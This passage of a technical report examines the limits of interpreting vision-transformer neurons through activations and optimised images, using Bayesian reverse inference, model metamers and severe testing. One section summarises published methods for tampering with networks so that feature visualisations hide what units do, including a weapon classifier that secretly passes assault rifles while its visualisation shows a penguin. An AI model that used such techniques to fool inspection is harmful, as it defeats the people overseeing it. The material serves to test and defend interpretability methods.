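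The same applies to settings. An image of calm water would suit value vector 2 of ViT-B/16, which promotes boathouses, gondolas and water buffalo, even though the image shows none of them. If a vector promotes only gondolas and its key's image shows calm water, the key and the value vector differ. The network then uses water as evidence for gondolas, so the image shows that evidence but not the class.

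Averages can also hide differences between neurons. A rate of 31% could mean that everyone recognises 31 of the 100 images, or that about three people in ten recognise each image. The experimenter should therefore report the result for every value vector. If ten people judge an image and each has a 12% chance of choosing the promoted class by luck, five or more will choose it for only about one image in 270. An image for which five or more people choose the promoted class is good evidence about its own neuron, whatever the average for the other 99.

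## What activations and optimised images cannot establish

A neuron may fire on a photograph of a spider, and ten people may agree that its optimised image shows a spider. This does not establish that the network represents a spider whenever the neuron fires, or that the image shows what the neuron does on ordinary photographs. Each conclusion needs a further premise, which is often false.

### From an active neuron to a represented class

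The usual argument has three steps:

1. The neuron is active on this image.
2. The neuron is active on photographs of barn spiders.
3. So the network represents a barn spider in this image.

The first premise can be measured once someone decides which tokens count and how high a coefficient must be, and the second comes from recordings. Even if both are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the neuron may also be active on other things. The argument would be valid if the neuron were active only on barn spiders, but photographs of barn spiders alone can't establish that.

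Bayes' rule gives the strength of the argument. Let C mean that the image shows the class, and F that the neuron fires:

P(C | F) = P(F | C)·P(C) / [P(F | C)·P(C) + P(F | not C)·P(not C)]

Suppose the neuron fires on 90% of barn spider images and on 1% of all others, and the 1,000 classes are equally common. Then

P(C | F) = (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) = 0.083

In ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 photographs, this neuron fires on 45 of the 50 barn spiders and on about 500 other images, so only about one in twelve of the images that activate it shows a barn spider. Firing multiplies the odds of a barn spider by about 90, but those odds start at only 1 to 999. For a barn spider to be as likely as not when the neuron fires, it would have to fire on no more than about 45 of the 49,950 other images.

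The result also depends on the number of classes in the test set. With the same two firing rates, the probability would be 48% among 100 equally common classes, 91% among ten and 99% among two. A neuron that looks like a reliable spider detector in a ten-class experiment may be unreliable on all of ImageNet.

The 8% figure does not show which classes the 500 other images come from. They could be all the photographs from ten related classes, in which case firing would reliably identify that group. They could also be scattered across the classes, with about one image for every two classes, and then there would be no such group. An experimenter can find out by listing the images.

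The calculation compares the neuron with what each image shows, which does not establish what the network represents. The network may misclassify some of the 500 images as "barn spider", in which case the neuron's activation could reflect the misclassification. Comparing the neuron's activations with the network's predictions as well as the labels would reveal this. Only an intervention can show whether later layers use the neuron.

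### The same inference in brain imaging

Brain researchers call this kind of argument reverse inference. Many of their experiments show that a mental process activates a region, and reverse inference concludes from activity in that region that the process took place. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, Poldrack (2006) pointed out that this argument commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, and used Bayes' rule to measure how much evidence it still provides.

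His example was Broca's area, a region that researchers associate with language. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, the region was active in 166 of the 869 that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8.5%). Observing activity there therefore multiplies the odds of language processing by 2.3, which would raise a probability of 50% before the scan to 69% after it.

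Poldrack cites a convention that treats a factor between 1 and 3 as weak evidence and one above 10 as strong. The invented neuron's factor of 90 would count as very strong, yet 11 in 12 of the images that activate it show something other than the class, because even a large factor is not enough when the class was very unlikely to begin with.

Reverse inference remains a problem in brain imaging. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a recent guide to another brain-imaging method, gives the example of the amygdala, which is reliably activated by fearful faces but also by learning, surprise and attention. Some researchers have concluded that all reverse inferences are invalid, but *When fixing problems kills personal development*, a brain-imaging study, rejects that conclusion as too pessimistic. Poldrack himself regards reverse inference as an imperfect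 tool that can help researchers discover mechanisms.

One remedy is to combine many experiments, so that researchers can see what else activates a region. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* does this to infer mental processes from brain activity. Henson (2006) describes another strategy, which uses qualitatively different patterns of activity to decide between competing theories. For example, one theory might be that a neuron responds to spiders, and another that it responds to webs. Photographs of empty webs and of spiders on bare walls would distinguish these theories, whereas more photographs of spiders in webs would not.

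Neural networks make these remedies much easier to apply, because an experimenter can record every neuron on every image. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), two of whom also worked on the 2023 study of value vectors, argue in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that the two fields share many such problems. They cite Poldrack on the difficulty of inferring function from recordings, but do not make the Bayesian calculation for neurons. They also warn against treating a component's location as an explanation of what it does. For instance, work on a language model showed that finding a fact in its middle MLP layers does not guarantee that intervening there will edit it.

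### Networks altered to mislead

An optimised image avoids some of these problems because it does not depend on which photographs a dataset contains. But it requires another assumption, that the neuron responds to a computed image as it does to a photograph.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which this premise is false. They added a small circuit to Inception V1 that distinguishes photographs from images being optimised. On a photograph, an altered unit behaves like the original, for example by responding to feathers. During optimisation it responds to something else, so the finished image may show a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. Altering all the units in the last layer reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the circuit sorted a few images wrongly.

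In a second network, ResNet50, they added units that stay inactive on photographs and become active only at the much higher activations that optimised images usually produce. The optimised images for all 512 units of one layer then looked nearly identical, while accuracy did not change.

Someone who inspected the architecture could discover these additions. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, showed that optimised images can be made misleading without them. They trained the network further, changing only its existing weights. This training steers the optimisation towards a chosen picture and penalises changes in the activations on photographs.

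Their clearest case uses a CLIP model's image network, which is a vision transformer, with a small classifier that detects weapons. The researchers trained the classifier to label assault rifles as harmless. An optimised image for the network's "assault rifle" direction would normally help an inspector notice the fault. After the manipulation, the image showed a penguin, although the direction still separated photographs of assault rifles from others perfectly. The classifier still recognised 98.0% of other weapons, compared with 99.3% before. In ViT-L/32, another vision transformer, the manipulation was less precise. The image took on the layout of the chosen picture, with shapes like sea lions on rocks, but did not reproduce it.

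Bareeva and colleagues propose a simple defence: looking at the photographs that activate the feature most. For the assault rifle direction, about 91 of the top 100 photographs were the same before and after the manipulation, and none showed a penguin. For a "wolf spider" unit in ResNet50 that they had manipulated to show a Dalmatian, about 72 were the same. The top photograph did show a Dalmatian, so anyone who looked only at that one would have been misled. The defence requires suitable test photographs and may fail on unusual inputs. It also doesn't stop every attack, since Geirhos and colleagues note that other researchers have manipulated the most activating photographs too.

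### What remains when nobody has tampered with the network

The networks that Geirhos and colleagues altered show that two networks can behave almost identically on photographs and completely differently on optimised images. Training on photographs therefore does not by itself ensure that a neuron's optimised image has anything to do with what the neuron normally does. This limit also applies to a standard ViT-B/16 that nobody has altered. The lack of alteration is a good answer only to the fear of deliberate deception, which Geirhos and colleagues accept may rarely be plausible.

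To find out whether this happens in practice, Geirhos and colleagues examined an unaltered Inception V1. They computed images for its classes and, in each layer, compared the activations from these images with those from photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and two photographs of different classes score 0. The computed images scored about 0 in the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third.

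This is a serious result, but the test is stricter on optimised images than it may appear, because it compares every unit in a layer. An image that isolated the cat perfectly would score lower for lacking the sofa and the carpet. The researchers also tested only one method, from 2017, on one convolutional network, and only for classes. An equivalent check for a key in block 11 of ViT-B/16 would take the key's optimised image and the photographs that activate the key most, and compare their activations in each earlier block. This check would be less informative about VITAL, which already adjusts its images to match the activations of photographs in several layers.

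Geirhos and colleagues also asked what an optimised image could guarantee if the optimisation worked perfectly. Suppose an observer knows which images give a neuron its highest and lowest activations, and knows those two values, but knows nothing else about the neuron. If the observer guesses the midpoint of the two values for any other image, the guess will be wrong by at most half the difference between them.

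The researchers prove that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule, there is another function with the same two extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image. This holds even if the observer knows that f is a neural network, or one that fits its training data as well as possible. No rule can guarantee a correct answer about whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum, either. Such guarantees need much stronger assumptions. For example, an observer who knows that the activation changes only very slowly as the image changes can reliably tell which extreme is closer.

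An optimised image may not distinguish neurons that respond differently to photographs. For example, two hypothetical neurons both reach their maximum activation of 1 on the same optimised image of a web. On photographs, the first has an activation of 0.9 for webs and 0.1 for tennis nets, while the second has 0.1 for webs and 0.9 for tennis nets. The image correctly shows something that maximally activates each neuron, but an observer can't use it to tell them apart, as they could with the neurons' activations on a photograph of a web and one of a tennis net.

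The theorem therefore limits what optimised images can establish on their own. It assumes that the observer has no recordings and needs a guarantee covering every possible function, including many that training would almost never produce. It does not show how often optimised images mislead people about ordinary networks. In the experiments described earlier, the images helped people predict activations on photographs, so they are not arbitrary in practice. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them, always together with photographs, to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it.

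### Images that look alike only to the network

In those experiments the network's response to a computed image differed from its response to photographs. An image can also produce the same response as a photograph even though people see no resemblance between the two. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, call such images model metamers. The term comes from research on colour vision, where metamers are physically different lights that look the same to people.

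To make a metamer, the researchers ran a photograph through a network and recorded all the activations at one stage. They started from random noise and changed its pixels in up to 24,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activations. They kept the result only if the match was better than any expected between unrelated images and the network gave both images the same class. When the activations at one stage match, those at all later stages match too, because the later stages receive only those activations as input.

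Participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "clock". For ten networks trained to recognise objects, participants recognised metamers from the early stages, but their accuracy fell almost to chance for those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. Networks trained without class labels gave similar results.

Feather and colleagues made the metamers more recognisable with adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify images correctly even when someone has altered them to mislead it. This helped in every version they tried, although metamers from late layers remained harder to recognise than photographs. A smoothness penalty, like those in many methods for optimising images, helped less and usually made the activations match less closely.

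The metamers limit what anyone can learn about an image from its activations. If a photograph of a bear and a patch of noise produce the same activations, a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder or a class projection must give the same reading for both. The reading "bear" indicates how the network will treat the image, and for photographs it may also reliably indicate what the image shows. But an image with this reading need not contain a bear that a person could see.

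An image that matched a photograph's complete state just before an MLP layer would give all 3,072 neurons the same coefficients as the photograph does at every token. An image optimised for one key only has to raise one of those coefficients, and the others are unconstrained. There is therefore even less reason to expect a strongly activating image to be recognisable.

An unrecognisable optimised image is therefore poor evidence that a key is unrelated to a class. The late metamers were also unrecognisable, although their activations came from photographs of easily recognisable things. A recognisable image is better evidence, as long as the class did not come from the constraints or a generator.

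Other networks usually failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet50. Across many networks and stages, people largely recognised the same metamers that other networks did. Much of what makes a metamer strange therefore seems specific to the network that produced it. This supports first checking optimised images with independent networks, before paying people to look at them.

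### One value vector as part of a sum

So far this report has considered neurons individually, but a network may spread information about a class over many value vectors. Suppose that 50 value vectors in a layer each have a similarity of 0.1 to the "barn spider" prototype, and one has a similarity of 0.9. The prototype and all 51 value vectors have length one, and on a certain photograph each value vector has a coefficient of 1. The 50 weak vectors together add 5 to the score for "barn spider", while the strong one adds 0.9.

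The class-value agreement score would pick out the strong vector, which supplies 15% of the total. Each weak vector would not stand out, because about nine of the 3,072 vectors in an MLP layer would reach a similarity of 0.1 with any given class by chance. An optimised image for the strong vector's key could be entirely accurate and still leave out most of the reason the layer promotes "barn spider".

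Combining the separate images doesn't show what the sum responds to either. For example, one neuron might respond to thin legs and another to webs, with both promoting "barn spider" equally. The image optimised for the first neuron is full of legs and gives coefficients of 5 and 0, while the image for the second is full of web and gives 0 and 5. A photograph of a spider in its web gives 3 and 3. The photograph has the highest total, but it doesn't maximise either neuron, and neither optimised image shows a spider.

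An experimenter who wants to picture the layer's combined contribution to class c could instead maximise

Σ_j m_j · (e_c·v_j)

where the sum runs over all neurons in the layer. The image would then reflect all the keys whose value vectors raise or lower the class score. It would no longer say anything about one particular value vector, and it would still be subject to everything said above about optimised images.

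Nobody seems to have measured how widely vision transformers spread a class over their value vectors. The 2023 study suggested that such a spread explains the weak alignment in its average-pooled model, but did not test this.

Groups of neurons can also make reverse inference more reliable, as Poldrack suggested for groups of brain regions, but the benefit depends on how much the neurons' errors overlap. If a second neuron also fires on 90% of barn spiders and 1% of other images, and the two make their mistakes independently, the probability of a barn spider when both fire is 89%, compared with 8% for one alone. If they fire on the same 500 wrong images, perhaps because both respond to webs, the second neuron adds almost nothing.

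Vilas and colleagues (2024) observed that interpretability researchers often choose their unit of analysis by habit. They regard key-value memories as a plausible basic operation of transformers, but distinguish the operations a network learns from the parts its designers gave it, such as single neurons. So a memory for "barn spider" might be a direction to which many neurons contribute. Studying directions instead of neurons would also help with polysemantic neurons, but it wouldn't remove the problem of the sum, because a class may depend on several directions.

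### How likely the evidence was to expose a false claim

Any of these methods can produce a result that fits the claim "this value vector and its key are about barn spiders". How much the result supports the claim depends on what would probably have happened if the claim were false. Vilas and colleagues recommend this standard, severe testing, which they take from a 2018 work by the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test is severe if a false claim would very probably have failed it.

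| Evidence | A false claim that could easily pass | A test that would probably expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A list of related top classes | The value vector singles out spiders, when the class matrix would group them for many vectors | Project random vectors through the same class matrix |
| The ten most activating photographs | Most images that fire the neuron show barn spiders | Draw a random sample from all the images that fire it |
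| An accurate linear probe | The network uses what the probe reads | Change the activations along the probe's direction |
| A fall in accuracy after removing neurons | These neurons matter especially for barn spiders | Remove many comparable sets of neurons |
| An optimised image that looks like a spider | The key responds to spiders in photographs | Record the key on spiders, webs and similar objects, each without the others |

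The neuron discussed above fires on 45 barn spiders and about 500 other images. Its top ten photographs may all show barn spiders, as in the earlier example with garden spiders, and the false claim in the second row would then pass. In a random sample of 20 images that make the neuron fire, the chance that at least half show barn spiders is about one in a million. The random sample is therefore a severe test of the claim and the top ten is not, although both require someone to look at only a few photographs.

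When neurons are removed, the severity of the test depends on the comparison sets. Suppose an experimenter runs the comparison proposed earlier for the 20 value vectors best aligned with "barn spider", but with 20 matched sets instead of one. If alignment made no difference, the aligned set would have only a 1 in 21 chance of causing the largest loss of accuracy for barn spiders. But the claim could still be true if the aligned set caused no unusual loss, because other neurons might have compensated.

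A claim about both a neuron's key and its value vector is easier to falsify than a claim about only one of them. For factual recall in language models, for example, Vilas and colleagues (2024) predict that certain keys should respond to a subject and that the matching value vectors should promote facts about it. The equivalent prediction for value vector 40 of ViT-B/32 is that its key responds to photographs of the spiders that the vector promotes. If value vectors were assigned to keys at random, a photograph that strongly activates the key would show one of the vector's top five classes in only about 1 in 200 cases.

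The same paper recommends testing methods on systems that researchers already understand. The networks altered by Geirhos and colleagues and by Bareeva and colleagues can be used for this, because their makers know what the units respond to in photographs. A method that reports a penguin detector in the weapon network has failed. Randomly reassigning the value vectors can also test the analysts. If they find a convincing match between optimised images and class projections as often after the reassignment as before, they would have found one whether or not it existed.
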